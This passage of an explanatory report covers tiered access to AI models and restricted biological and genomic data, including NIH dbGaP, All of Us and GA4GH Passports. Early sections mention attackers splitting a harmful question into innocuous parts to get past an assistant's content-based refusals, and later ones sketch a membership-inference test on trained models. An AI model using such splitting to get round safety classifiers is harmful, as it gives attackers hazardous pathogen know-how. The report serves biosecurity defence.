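# Tiered access to AI models and biological data: deciding by role, project, training, institution and intended use

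## What tiered access is and how a system decides who gets what

Tiered access is the practice of giving users different permissions to the same resource, such as a collection of genetic records, an AI model or a laboratory machine, according to stated criteria. In biology, the argument for it begins with the fact that people with good and bad intentions can ask the same question. A virologist designing a vaccine needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might a person who wants a virus that antibodies miss. If both ask an AI assistant, the wording of the question is not enough to decide whether it should answer.

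Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes a grey zone of dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A company that judges these requests by content alone turns away researchers with good reasons to ask and answers attackers who have split one plainly harmful question into several ordinary ones. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat helps little, because anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Wybitul proposes using context from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

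The alternative to tiered access is uniform access, which gives every user the same permissions. An owner can open a resource to everyone, for instance by publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The owner can also block a function for everyone, as when an assistant refuses every question about a family of pathogens. Both options save work, because nobody has to inspect documents, wait for a committee or keep a database that links names to questions. But an owner who opens a resource to virologists this way also opens it to attackers, and can't block attackers without blocking virologists too.

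Tiered access lies between these. It matches permissions to people more closely but requires checking them, and how much of a burden that is depends on where the owner puts the checks. Wybitul points out that if a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users are no worse off, because they can either accept the refusal they would have had anyway or prove who they are. Checks on material that used to be open do burden them. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries to an assistant. That is a small share of the company's traffic, but biologists presumably send most of those queries and would therefore face most of the checks.

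### Five grounds for a decision

Under existing and proposed schemes, owners decide whom to approve using five criteria: the person's role, project, training, institution and intended use.

A role is a job or function. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, note that a role can stand for competence (a pharmacist), authority (a project supervisor) or a duty that rotates (the physician on call). Competence and authority can differ, since a manager who could run several departments may have charge of only one. The title "postdoctoral researcher" is therefore fair evidence of skill and position, but weak evidence that the holder needs a particular pathogen genome and no evidence of what the holder intends to do with it.

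Approval of a project is better evidence of need, because someone has read a description of the work and agreed that it requires the resource. The US National Institutes of Health decides access to restricted human genetic data this way. But because approval comes before the work, it cannot show that the researcher kept to the plan, and it no longer shows a need once the project ends.

A training certificate shows that someone learned the rules and passed a test on a certain date. Training should help prevent accidents, but it is close to worthless against malice, because a course in handling a pathogen safely also makes a hostile student more capable. Training also does not confer authority. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a woman who works as a gate guard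 for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at the weekend. Her training as a guard does not entitle her to guard the second company's gate.

An institution's signature adds a second party that can supervise the user and answer for misconduct. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests AI models refuse, recommends that models open one class of content to verified scientists with institutional oversight and refuse another class to almost everyone. But a signature cannot show that every member of staff is honest, and requiring one excludes competent people who have no institution. Wybitul sees a similar problem with national certificates, which researchers in some countries cannot obtain, and suggests approving those researchers manually in the meantime.

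Intended use bears most directly on harm, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Byun and Li write in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* that letting users declare their own purpose "requires complete trust on the users". A declaration becomes more useful later, when a reviewer can compare it with what the user did.

All of these criteria are better indicators of competence and accountability than of intent. A hostile expert in a well-run laboratory can meet every one of them, and Lampson notes in *Computer Security in the Real World* that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way into a system. Wybitul gives a high-level proposal and does not test how well a certificate or an affiliation predicts conduct.

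### From roles to rules

Designers of computer systems have worked on such decisions for decades. In role-based access control, permissions attach to a role and a person gets them by holding it. Sandhu and colleagues describe two lists, one pairing users with roles and the other pairing roles with permissions. When a person begins a session of work, they switch on some or all of their roles. The permissions for session s are then

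permissions(s) = { p : the list pairs p with some role r that is active in s }

A person may do anything that at least one of their active roles allows. When a researcher changes jobs, the administrator changes their role without editing the permissions. Someone with a powerful role can keep it switched off until their work requires it. Administrators can also make one role a prerequisite for another, so that only someone already on a project can become a tester for it. They can also forbid one employee from holding two particular roles, such as ordering goods and paying for them. OpenAI's biology programmes use roles inside a customer's workspace.

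Roles become clumsy when access depends on several facts at once. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records that staff may open only after recent privacy training. With roles alone, an administrator needs one role for nurses with recent training, another for nurses without it, and so on for every other job. This growth in the number of roles is known as "role explosion". An institute with five jobs, twelve projects, valid or lapsed training, a signed or unsigned agreement and three purposes could need 5 × 12 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 roles to cover every combination.

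Attribute-based access control avoids this problem by applying a rule when a request is made. The rule combines facts about the subject (the person or program that asks), facts about the object (the dataset, model or machine), the operation, and conditions such as the time or place. A role is one attribute among several. The owner can write the rule without knowing who will request access, so the method suits a resource that outsiders share, provided that someone reliable vouches for each outsider's attributes.

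Someone now has to keep the attributes accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest scoring each attribute for its freshness, its accuracy and the standing of the body that issued it. Lampson prefers a simpler system because, in his view, security is so complicated that people hardly ever set it up correctly. He thinks ordinary users need at most three categories: me, my group or company, and the world. That is hard to dispute for everyday files, but "my group" is too coarse for a pathogen dataset, and a rule with five conditions is still short enough for an administrator to read and check.

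Purpose needs some machinery of its own. Byun and Li arrange purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below, and label each item of data with purposes that its owner allows and purposes that its owner prohibits. The system grants a request if the purpose of the request lies in this set:

(allowed purposes and everything below them) minus (prohibited purposes and everything above or below them)

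A tree of purposes might divide "research" into "vaccine design" and "diagnostics". If the owner allows research but prohibits diagnostics, a request for vaccine design succeeds, but a request that gives only "research" as its purpose fails because research includes diagnostics. Counting vagueness against the applicant seems right for hazardous data.

The system must also determine the user's true purpose. Byun and Li consider assigning a purpose to each application, but this fails when one application serves many purposes. They also consider inferring the purpose from context, which is hard to do accurately. They settle for asking users to state their purpose and checking that their role allows them to claim it. This check stops a marketing clerk from claiming to be shipping parcels, but a shipping clerk can still make that claim falsely.

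### Identifying, authorising, enforcing, checking

Access control has four steps, though companies tend to speak of the first, "verifying users", as if it were the whole process. Identification, or authentication, establishes who is asking, and Wybitul puts the cost of commercial identity checks at under two dollars per user. Authorisation decides what that person may do. Sandhu and Samarati insist on this distinction in *Access Control*. A passport scan, for example, can confirm someone's name but can't determine what they should be allowed to see. Enforcement places a mechanism between the user and the resource to allow only what has been authorised. Audit examines the logs afterwards.

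Any of these can fail while the others work. An attacker with a stolen password gets the victim's permissions, even if the system authorises and enforces them correctly. Enforcement often stops at the edge of the system because, as Sandhu and Samarati observe, a user who may read data can usually pass it on to someone who may not, without the owner's knowledge. *BioFirewall* (2026), a prototype that screens biological designs made with AI agents, enforces its tiers in code, and no tier unlocks a design that the screen has refused. It leaves proof that a user deserves a tier to an outside credentialing body that does not exist, and provides only a way to connect one, "an integration point rather than a deployed authority".

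Access systems also differ in their defaults. Sandhu and Samarati call a policy closed if the system denies everything except what is expressly permitted, and open if it permits everything except what is forbidden. Wybitul's scheme applies a closed policy to requests in the grey zone. The company refuses them until the user has shown the right credential, so splitting up a harmful question no longer helps an attacker who lacks one.

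Audit is the step that owners most easily neglect. Lampson explains that people with too little access complain at once because they cannot do their work, whereas nobody notices too much access until an audit or an obvious attack. As a result, permissions accumulate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests watching for signs such as use above the volume expected of a user and abrupt changes in an account's activity. Audit also deters misuse, and Lampson holds that everyday security depends more on police than on locks. Deterrence is less adequate for pathogens. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, but catching the culprit does not undo the release of a virus, so control of the most hazardous material has to depend more on the earlier steps.

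### What an owner can tier

How much control an owner keeps after granting access depends on what the owner hands over. A data owner can allow a download and no longer see how the copy is used, or keep the data in a trusted research environment, a secured computer system where approved users do their analysis. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes how this second option works. Users bring their code to the data, and only outputs that have passed a risk check may leave.

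Model weights are the hardest thing to share in tiers, because anyone who holds a copy can run and alter the model without supervision, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Deciding who receives the weights is especially important for biological AI tools, the models that predict or design sequences and structures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological foundation models do not represent intent and cannot refuse a request, so most of the safety has to come from external controls.

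An application programming interface (API) lets people use a model on its owner's computers without receiving the weights. The owner can log requests, limit how many are made, and close accounts. The owner can also restrict fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, for example by requiring users to submit the dataset to an internal team first. Some of these controls are built into software, and others are procedures that people follow. *Structured access* (2022) illustrates the difference with a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and reject anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis.

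Within an API, an owner can also vary the strictness of a safety classifier, a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and stops those it rates too risky. If the classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1, a company might stop answers above 0.3 for the public and above 0.7 for verified virologists. An answer that scores 0.5 would then reach only the virologists, although both groups use the same underlying model. For borderline scores, Wybitul suggests measures short of refusal, such as extra logging and a further review before the answer goes out. He also considers training a separate model for each level of access, which is more robust because the lower-level models lack the dangerous knowledge, but a company might have to maintain dozens of versions.

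When an AI agent is connected to laboratory equipment, its permissions can lead to physical acts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for safeguards on the whole system that connects agents to equipment, as well as on the underlying model. Hu and colleagues say that a program can be a subject in access control if it acts on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to do what it does. An agent that books time on a robot should therefore have no more permission than the person who sent it.

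### An invented institute

Consider a vaccine institute that owns an AI assistant, a restricted pathogen dataset and a laboratory robot. Everyone there can use the assistant in its ordinary setting. The institute restricts a specialist setting, in which the safety classifier lets through more virology. One rule covers all three resources, and the system denies any request that does not satisfy it:

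permit if role AND current project AND valid training AND signed institutional agreement AND matching purpose

The institute decides for each resource which roles, courses and purposes will do.

| Resource | Roles accepted | Training required | Purposes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, specialist setting | all five roles below | biosecurity course | vaccine design |
| Pathogen dataset | student, postdoctoral researcher, principal investigator, visitor | biosecurity and data-handling courses | vaccine design |
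| Robot | technician | biosecurity course and robot certificate | vaccine design; running approved protocols |

Five people request each resource. The postdoctoral researcher, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) and the visiting collaborator have completed all the training. The technician has the biosecurity course and the robot certificate, and the student has only the biosecurity course. The principal investigator's project expired last month, but the other four people are on a current one. The visiting collaborator's home university has not signed the agreement. The technician gives "running approved protocols" as the purpose of each request, and the others give "vaccine design".

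| Person | Assistant, specialist setting | Pathogen dataset | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | permitted | denied: training | denied: role, training |
| Trained postdoctoral researcher | permitted | permitted | denied: role |
| Principal investigator, project expired | denied: project | denied: project | denied: role, project |
| Visiting collaborator | denied: institution | denied: institution | denied: role, institution |
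| Robot technician | denied: purpose | denied: role, training, purpose | permitted |

The system permits four of the fifteen requests. Open access would have permitted all fifteen, and a uniform block none. A rule based on role alone would have permitted ten, so the other four conditions account for six refusals: two because the project had expired, one because the student lacked a required course, two because the agreement was unsigned, and one because of the technician's purpose.

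Some of those refusals may be wrong. The principal investigator probably knows the dataset better than anyone and could open it a month ago. Refusing access is correct if the work is over, but if the renewal is just waiting to be processed, it is a false rejection, meaning that the system keeps out a person it should admit. Seven of the eleven refusals rest on a single condition, so one late or mistaken record could change the decision in each. If each of the five records is right 98% of the time for a person who deserves access, and errors are independent, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Since every condition must hold, nearly one deserving request in ten is refused because of a record error.

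False acceptance is the admission of someone the system should keep out. A postdoctoral researcher who intends harm gets the specialist assistant and the dataset because they meet every condition. The one obstacle is the robot, which only the technician may run. The institute separates these roles as an old precaution does, by not letting the same employee order goods and pay for them. This works as long as the technician would notice something wrong. But researchers hand designs to technicians every day, and permission to run the robot depends on the technician's credentials, not on the design, so stopping a dangerous design at that point requires checking the design itself.

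## Human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health: approval by project

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds much of the country's medical research, has controlled access to the genetic data of study volunteers since 2007. Its main database for these data is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. A genotype is the set of DNA variants that a person carries, and a phenotype is anything observable about that person, such as a diagnosis or the result of a memory test. According to an early NIH overview, the studies in dbGaP had more than a million participants. Anyone can use parts of the database, but researchers need NIH's approval to use the rest, which includes records on individual people.

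Removing names from these records does not make them anonymous, because the DNA itself can identify someone. At a position in the genome where two versions of the DNA are equally common, a quarter of people carry two copies of the first version, a quarter carry two copies of the second, and half carry one of each. Two unrelated people match at that position with probability (1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 0.375. At 30 such independent positions, they match with probability 0.375³⁰, or about one in six trillion, and there are only about eight billion people. Genetic datasets often cover hundreds of thousands of positions. So someone who has a named person's DNA results, perhaps from a genealogy website, could find that person's record in a study and read their medical details.

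Consent is the other reason for restricting the data. Some participants agree to any kind of research, others only to research on a particular disease or by non-profit organisations. The institution that submits a dataset passes these limits on to NIH as "data use limitations", which resemble the purpose labels that Byun and Li attach to items of data. Acceptable use therefore depends on the project as well as the person. Even a trustworthy cancer researcher has no right to data that participants gave only for diabetes research. *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (White, 2025), an appeal court's opinion, also mentions the concern that fewer people will volunteer for studies if researchers use the data in misleading or degrading ways.

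### One request, from application to close-out

Suppose a professor wants to know whether certain variants affect how patients respond to a schizophrenia drug, and dbGaP holds a suitable dataset.

NIH first checks the applicant's role. Under NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees of their institution, at the level of a professor or senior researcher, who directly oversee laboratory staff. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students can't apply, but they may work on the data under an eligible supervisor. The rule makes sense if the purpose is accountability, since a supervisor can enforce the terms on a whole laboratory. But it is a poor measure of competence, because a postdoctoral researcher often knows more about the analysis than the professor responsible for it.

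The professor then writes a research use statement of one or two paragraphs describing the project and its intended use. NIH posts the statement on the dbGaP website with the professor's name and institution, where other scientists can compare it with what the professor later publishes.

The request next goes to the university's signing official, who can legally bind the university. This step checks the institution. By signing, the official vouches that the professor is in good standing and that the university has followed its own policies and obtained ethics approval where the dataset requires it. The professor must also name an information technology director, who is responsible for the security of the university's computers. A colleague at another university who wants to analyse the same data must submit a separate request through their own institution, with the same project title and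 research use statement.

After the official signs, the request goes to the data access committee that each dataset in dbGaP has, which decides whether the project may use the data. The committee compares the research use statement with the data use limitations, so it assesses the project and the intended use together. It may ask for more information if the intent is unclear or if it fears harm to a group of people, such as stigma. It then approves the request, rejects it or returns it for revision.

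The terms of use are in the Data Use Certification, an agreement between NIH, the professor and the university. The professor and the laboratory may use the data only for the approved project. They may not try to identify or contact participants, generate images of their faces, or pass the data to anyone outside the request. They must report a security breach within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. Signing the agreement does not screen applicants, but it gives NIH grounds to penalize violations later.

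Approval lasts for one year. To renew it, the professor reports how the laboratory has used the data, what it has published and whether anyone broke the rules. Renewal checks whether the project is still current and whether the data were used as stated, but the main evidence is the professor's own report. At close-out, when the project ends, the laboratory must destroy its copies, except for an encrypted minimum to support its published results, which it may not use for new questions. A professor who changes universities has to close the project and apply again from the new university.

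None of these steps requires a training certificate. The professor and the laboratory only confirm that they have read the rules, which is much weaker evidence that they know them than passing a test. NIH does require training in some cases. COGR (2024), an association of research universities, lists security training among the new obligations of "developers", who use controlled data to build software tools. Users of one large study of children's brains must now complete training and pass a test.

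### Refusals and delays

NIH's early overview lists 30,374 requests and 20,272 approvals since 2007, an approval rate of 67%. The remaining third may include requests that were still waiting or that the committees had returned for revision, so they were not necessarily all rejected. Approvals had reached 42,292 by July 2018, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, and more than 92,000 by January 2026, according to McIntire's New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026). If the two later totals count the same kind of request, NIH approved about 6,600 requests a year after mid-2018, compared with fewer than 4,000 a year before. None of these totals shows how many applicants failed in recent years or how long the successful ones waited.

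Many refusals seem to have little to do with risk. NIH lists three common reasons for rejection: an ethics approval letter that does not meet the requirements, a research use statement that conflicts with the data use limitations, and errors about personnel. Personnel errors include naming a collaborator from another institution and giving a personal email address for the signing official. Only the second reason concerns what the researcher wants to do. Researchers rejected for either of the other reasons can correct the mistake and resubmit, so a legitimate project rejected this way mostly loses time.

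*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned and colleagues, 2019) described the delays and opaque decisions that cancer researchers met when they sought data from public repositories. Such delays can matter a great deal to a small team. The paper shows what applicants could face at the time, but it does not measure the typical wait, then or now.

Applicants can now track their requests through an online portal, and a committee that rejects a request gives its reason in a comment. NIH (2025) ordered its controlled-access repositories to adopt standard access procedures from November 2025 and transparency standards from February 2026. Common procedures should help researchers who need data from several repositories, though committees can still be slow to decide.

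### Violations by approved users

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes 38 cases between 2007 and July 2018, about one for every 1,100 approved requests. In seven of them, researchers went beyond the project that NIH had approved, and NIH suspended them for three or six months. Other users emailed unencrypted data, posted participants' details on a public website or uploaded a dataset to a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. NIH imposed fixed suspensions in 14 of the 38 cases, and none lasted longer than six months.

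At least a dozen of the cases came from bugs in NIH's software or mistakes by its committees. In one, a bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In others, NIH mislabelled datasets, so the limits on using one group of participants' data were applied to another group's.

The count has since risen. McIntire found at least 63 incidents since 2007 in government records covering NIH's human genomic repositories, equal to about 0.07% of 92,000 approvals. But this counts only the incidents that someone noticed. McIntire quotes a warning from the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, that NIH "may be missing violations that go unreported by researchers". The office found that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads properly.

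The best-documented case shows how a misleading statement can defeat approval by project. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a professor at Cleveland State University, sent NIH three requests for data on the cognition and mental health of around 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area. The first was to compare cognitive ability between the sexes, the second to test whether ancestry predicts mental health, and the third to study how well polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, predict educational attainment and schizophrenia across ethnic groups. In August 2019 Pesta and three co-authors published a paper proposing that genetics partly explains differences in average intelligence between racial groups. According to McIntire, the group had expected NIH to refuse data for a study of race and intelligence, and one collaborator had written before the first request that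 a focus on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data.

Pesta denies misleading NIH. According to White, Pesta said his focus had changed over time and that the third request, which named intelligence as a variable, covered the new topic. In May 2021 NIH found three violations. Research he reported under the second request did not match what he had proposed, he had uploaded data to an unapproved online service that predicts people's appearance from DNA, and he had failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed. On appeal, NIH rejected his argument about the third request because it judged the work against the second. NIH barred him from its restricted data for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever given a lead investigator. The university dismissed him, and in November 2025 the court rejected his claim that the dismissal violated his right to free speech.

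The project could have been stopped at almost every step. The signing official and the committee approved all three requests. Pesta renewed the second request the day before the paper appeared and did not mention the paper. In September 2019, after other scientists had complained, NIH ordered him to stop work on the data, but in December it approved a renewal of the third request. McIntire reports that about a year after the order, NIH also gave him data from a second study, of more than 11,000 children, and did not explain why.

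In this case the discovery depended on other scientists reading the published paper and objecting. Someone who meant to use restricted data for blackmail or to build a weapon would not publish. The penalty also came too late to recover the data. Pesta said he had destroyed his copy, but he could not say whether a graduate student had made another from the computer in his home. A trusted research environment, which keeps the data on the owner's system, would have made such copying much harder.

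NIH could not always rely on the institution either. In 2024, a researcher in China obtained the children's study's data by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to a former NIH official and a director of the study. NIH told McIntire that it has since made changes to prevent this kind of fraud.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

NIH has tightened the scheme since the start of 2025, mostly by adding conditions on institutions and their computers. The current version of the Data Use Certification took effect on 25 January 2025 and requires laboratories to follow updated security practices. According to the University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management*, this means they must secure downloaded data to NIST 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive government information on outside organisations' systems. NIH's own secure computing environments already meet the standard,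 so a university with weak computer security has a reason to use them instead of downloading the data.

A second rule, in effect from 4 April 2025, bars institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using NIH's controlled-access repositories (*Implementation Update*, 2025). An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the rule also ended projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The rule covered 21 databases and halted projects with collaborators in those countries, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025).

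NIH presents the rule as protection for Americans' sensitive data against foreign governments. A government can compel an institution on its territory to hand over data, and a committee that reads research use statements cannot assess that risk. But the rule bars a Chinese cancer researcher with an excellent project as well as an intelligence service, and it works only if NIH can tell where an applicant actually works. The researcher who faked an American affiliation in 2024 was evading an existing ban on sharing that dataset with adversarial countries.

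The September 2025 standards apply to the repositories themselves. By 25 February 2026, every repository on NIH's list had to comply with common rules for submission, access, security and transparency, or move its data to one that did. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a single policy for all its controlled-access data on human participants, with changes to the 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy, on which the dbGaP rules are based. The public could comment until 18 March 2026. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) appeared in April, when the policy was still a draft. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) revised the terms for developers that same month.

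### Models trained on restricted data

All these rules assume that NIH and the laboratory know which files contain the data. Generative AI, which learns from examples to produce new ones, makes that harder to know. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the examples it has seen. The model usually learns general patterns, such as which variants tend to occur together, but it can also memorise individual examples, especially rare or repeated ones. A model that had memorised a participant's genotype might complete it when given the first part. Anyone who received the weights would then have some of the restricted data without applying for it.

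A model can also reveal who took part in a study, even if it never reproduces a record. Someone who already has a named person's genome can compare how probable it is under two models, one trained on the study and one trained on similar people outside it:

score = log P(genome | model trained on the study) − log P(genome | comparison model)

A score much higher than those of people known to be outside the study suggests that the person was in it. If the study recruited only patients with schizophrenia, knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. The test fails if the model responds to the genomes it was trained on in the same way as to other genomes. Developers can reduce any difference by adding random noise during training, but it is hard to prove that they have eliminated it, because a new attack may extract information that earlier ones could not.

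NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) treats a generative model trained on restricted data, including its weights, as a "data derivative" subject to the same terms as the data. Researchers may train a model on restricted data if NIH has approved that use. They may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they must delete it at project close-out. They may not paste restricted data into a public AI tool, because that gives the data to the company that runs the tool.

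The rule applies until NIH issues further guidance, and NIH called it a pause in a later request for comments. It covers only generative models, although a model that just predicts a disease can also reveal who was in its training data. To enforce the rule, NIH largely has to trust the laboratory to delete the file, as it does with a downloaded dataset.

These restrictions place a considerable burden on honest researchers, who can publish a paper about a model but cannot release the model for others to test. A laboratory that wants to keep using the model has to keep renewing the project. NIH's notice allows such renewals but makes no exception for a model when every known attempt to extract a genome from it has failed.

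## All of Us and GA4GH Passports: approval by person and training

NIH also runs the All of Us Research Program, a database of medical records, survey answers, DNA and other data from volunteers across the United States. The program approves researchers rather than their projects, so they can start a study without asking a committee first. In June 2026, NIH (2026) released data from more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes.

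According to its *Data Access Framework*, the All of Us Research Program can approve users rather than individual projects because participants consent to general research use. Their consent does not restrict the data to particular diseases or to non-profit work, so a committee would have much less to compare than at dbGaP, where it has to check each project against the limits on each dataset.

### What the tiers contain

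All of Us began with three tiers. The programme's *Glossary* of July 2026 lists a fourth, for data too sensitive for ordinary approval.

| Tier | Contents | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | summary statistics about groups of participants | anyone, without logging in |
| Registered | individual health records, survey answers, physical measurements and data from wearable devices, altered to hide identities | approved researchers |
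| Controlled | the same kinds of data with fewer alterations, plus genomes | approved researchers with further training, if their institution's agreement covers this tier |
| Controlled Tier Plus | more sensitive and detailed data for specialised projects | approved researchers who complete further application steps |

In the public tier, All of Us rounds counts up to the next multiple of 20. A group of 1,245 people appears as 1,260, and any group smaller than 20 appears as 20, so a visitor can't tell whether one participant in a state has a rare diagnosis or nineteen do.

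The registered tier has records on individuals, so All of Us does more to hide their identities. It removes free text such as doctors' notes, leaves out everyone over 89, and combines the less common answers about race. It also moves all of a participant's dates back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 365. If that number is 100, clinic visits on 3 and 17 March become visits on 23 November and 7 December of the previous year. A researcher can still see that the visits were 14 days apart, but someone who knows when a neighbour went to the clinic can't use the date to find the neighbour's record.

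Registered-tier users see only the state where a participant lives. Controlled-tier users see the first three digits of the participant's ZIP code, according to NIH's *Research*, and can also work with genomes. A few dozen positions in a genome are enough to single out a person, and All of Us cannot make genomes less precise, as it does with dates, without spoiling them for research. It therefore has to protect genomes mostly by controlling who uses them and where.

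### Getting approved

First, an official who can sign contracts for the researcher's institution must sign a Data Use and Registration Agreement (DURA) with All of Us, regardless of the researcher's own qualifications. This can take between a week and a year, according to *Access and DURA Support Questions*. The agreement may cover the registered tier alone or the controlled tier as well, and some institutions also require each researcher to sign an individual agreement. The institution supplies a list of its email domains, and All of Us accepts an address at one of them as evidence that the holder belongs to the institution.

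The researcher then sets up two-step login, proves their identity through one of two online services, completes training in the responsible conduct of research and signs a code of conduct. Based on the estimates in *How to Register*, these steps take between 50 minutes and a little over two hours in total. The controlled tier requires additional training, according to the programme's *Register* page. Unlike dbGaP, the programme has no rule about seniority, and students can register.

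A doctoral student could start working with individual records the same day if their university has already signed the agreement, while a professor at a university that has not signed might wait a year for reasons unrelated to the professor, the project or the data.

The framework envisaged admitting people without an institutional affiliation after an initial trial period, but as of August 2026 they still couldn't register. The programme's guidance on companies is inconsistent. *How to Register* limits access to academic, health care, non-profit and government institutions, while *Access and DURA Support Questions* allows commercial researchers to register once their employer has signed.

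Approval lasts for a year. According to the All of Us Research Program, researchers renew it by taking refresher modules, signing the code again and confirming their contact details and affiliation. Someone who moves to another institution can keep their account and studies if the new institution has signed an agreement that covers the same tier. A dbGaP user who moves has to close the project and apply again.

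The number of users has grown quickly. An early poster, *Researcher Workbench*, counted more than 2,800 registered researchers and 385 institutions. By May 2024 the programme had more than 10,000 registered researchers, according to its *Researcher Communications Hub*. NIH's 2026 announcement credits nearly 23,000 researchers with writing just over 1,400 papers. That would require an average of about 16 authors per paper, even if nobody wrote more than one, so the figure more likely counts everyone who has registered.

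### Review after the work has begun

For each study, an approved researcher creates a workspace, an area on the programme's computers for the data and the analysis. The researcher must describe the study in plain language, and All of Us publishes the description in a directory with the names and affiliations of the people working on the study.

The programme's *Research Projects Directory* listed 17,073 active projects on 26 March 2025. At the recent pace of dbGaP approvals, about 6,600 a year, NIH's committees would have needed two and a half years to approve that many. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of All of Us, because some of its workspaces are for teaching and a person can open one just to try an idea. But that freedom is also a benefit, because researchers who have to write an application and find a signing official for every idea will try fewer of them.

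All of Us has a Resource Access Board that can review projects, rather than a committee that must approve them beforehand. Its members include participants and specialists in research ethics and privacy. Anyone who reads the directory can ask the board to review a project, and the board also does routine audits. The programme's *Policy Questions* explains that research normally continues during a review, although the board may ask for a pause if it is very concerned. If it finds a violation, it can request changes or recommend that the programme end the project or disable the researcher's account. The framework also lets it recommend publishing the violator's name.

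Approving the person instead of each project gives up two kinds of protection. Some analyses take only an afternoon, so the board may not see a project until the researcher has finished with the data. Approval is also much broader than at dbGaP, where a request covers named datasets. A dishonest person who gets into the controlled tier can study data on hundreds of thousands of people and open a new workspace for each purpose without anyone's permission.

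Review in advance is poor protection against a misleading project description, as the Pesta case showed. It is better at finding conflicts between an honestly described project and the participants' consent, but few of these arise in All of Us because its consent is broad. By not reviewing projects in advance, All of Us mainly loses an early look at studies that could stigmatise a group. Its code of conduct forbids such studies, but researchers don't always recognise that theirs is one. The programme encourages them to ask the board for advice when they create a workspace.

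All of Us compensates for light scrutiny of projects by keeping the data on its own platform. Users may not download individual records or send them to an outside AI service, even if the service stores nothing. They may export only results that cover at least 20 people. It also goes further than NIH's rule on generative models by currently forbidding users to export any model trained on individual records. Users can share such a model with other approved users inside the platform.

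The institution also helps supervise its researchers. Every month it receives a list of those who are registered, with details of their workspaces, and it can ask All of Us to remove someone. A careful administrator could notice a former employee on the list, or a project that made no sense for the person's department, but at a large university there may be hundreds of workspaces to look through.

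### What the training can do

The required training has three courses. The first introduces the programme and its rules, the second covers research ethics, including studies that stigmatise people, and the third covers data security and privacy. A new user can expect to spend 30 to 90 minutes on all three.

The training plausibly prevents some mistakes. A well-meaning researcher might not guess that publishing a table with five patients in one cell breaks the rules, or that pasting a record into a chatbot counts as disclosing it. Several of the dbGaP violations were mistakes like these, such as emailing unencrypted data. Training will do little to stop deliberate misuse.

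A record of completion does not show whether the courses change what researchers do. Every user of individual records has taken the training, so All of Us has no untrained group to compare them with. It could get some evidence by giving refresher modules to randomly chosen users at different times and counting how often each group tried to export forbidden data. Without such a comparison, the case for the training rests on common sense. That may be enough to justify a course that takes only 90 minutes, but it is a weak basis for treating the certificate as evidence that someone can safely be given access to more dangerous material.

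### Passports: checking a researcher from a distance

All of Us checks its own users, but a researcher who needs data from six archives may have to prove the same facts six times. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that writes standards for sharing genetic and health data, has tried to make such proofs reusable across archives. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a digital record of who a researcher is and what they may use. All of Us also uses the term "data passport", but only as the name of its own access policy.

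The standard supports three levels of access. Open data are available to everyone. For registered access, the data provider checks that the applicant is a genuine ("bona fide") researcher and the applicant accepts the terms of use, but no one reviews a project. For controlled access, a data access committee must approve the proposed research. "Controlled" is therefore stricter here than in All of Us, where an approved person can enter the controlled tier without a committee approving the study.

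A GA4GH Passport contains statements called visas, which come in five types. One records a committee's approval to use a dataset. Others record that the person is a researcher, has accepted certain terms, or holds a certain role at an institution. The last type confirms that two accounts belong to the same person, which matters because a researcher may use one email address with a committee and another with a computing service.

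Consider a lecturer at the University of Cambridge who wants to analyse a restricted dataset on a cloud computing service. The university records that she is a member of its faculty, and a committee records that it has approved her project. An issuer turns each record into a visa and adds a digital signature, a code that only the issuer can produce but that anyone can verify. When she logs in, a service called a broker collects her visas into her Passport. The cloud service then opens the dataset if

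issuer trusted AND signature valid AND visa current AND visa covers this dataset

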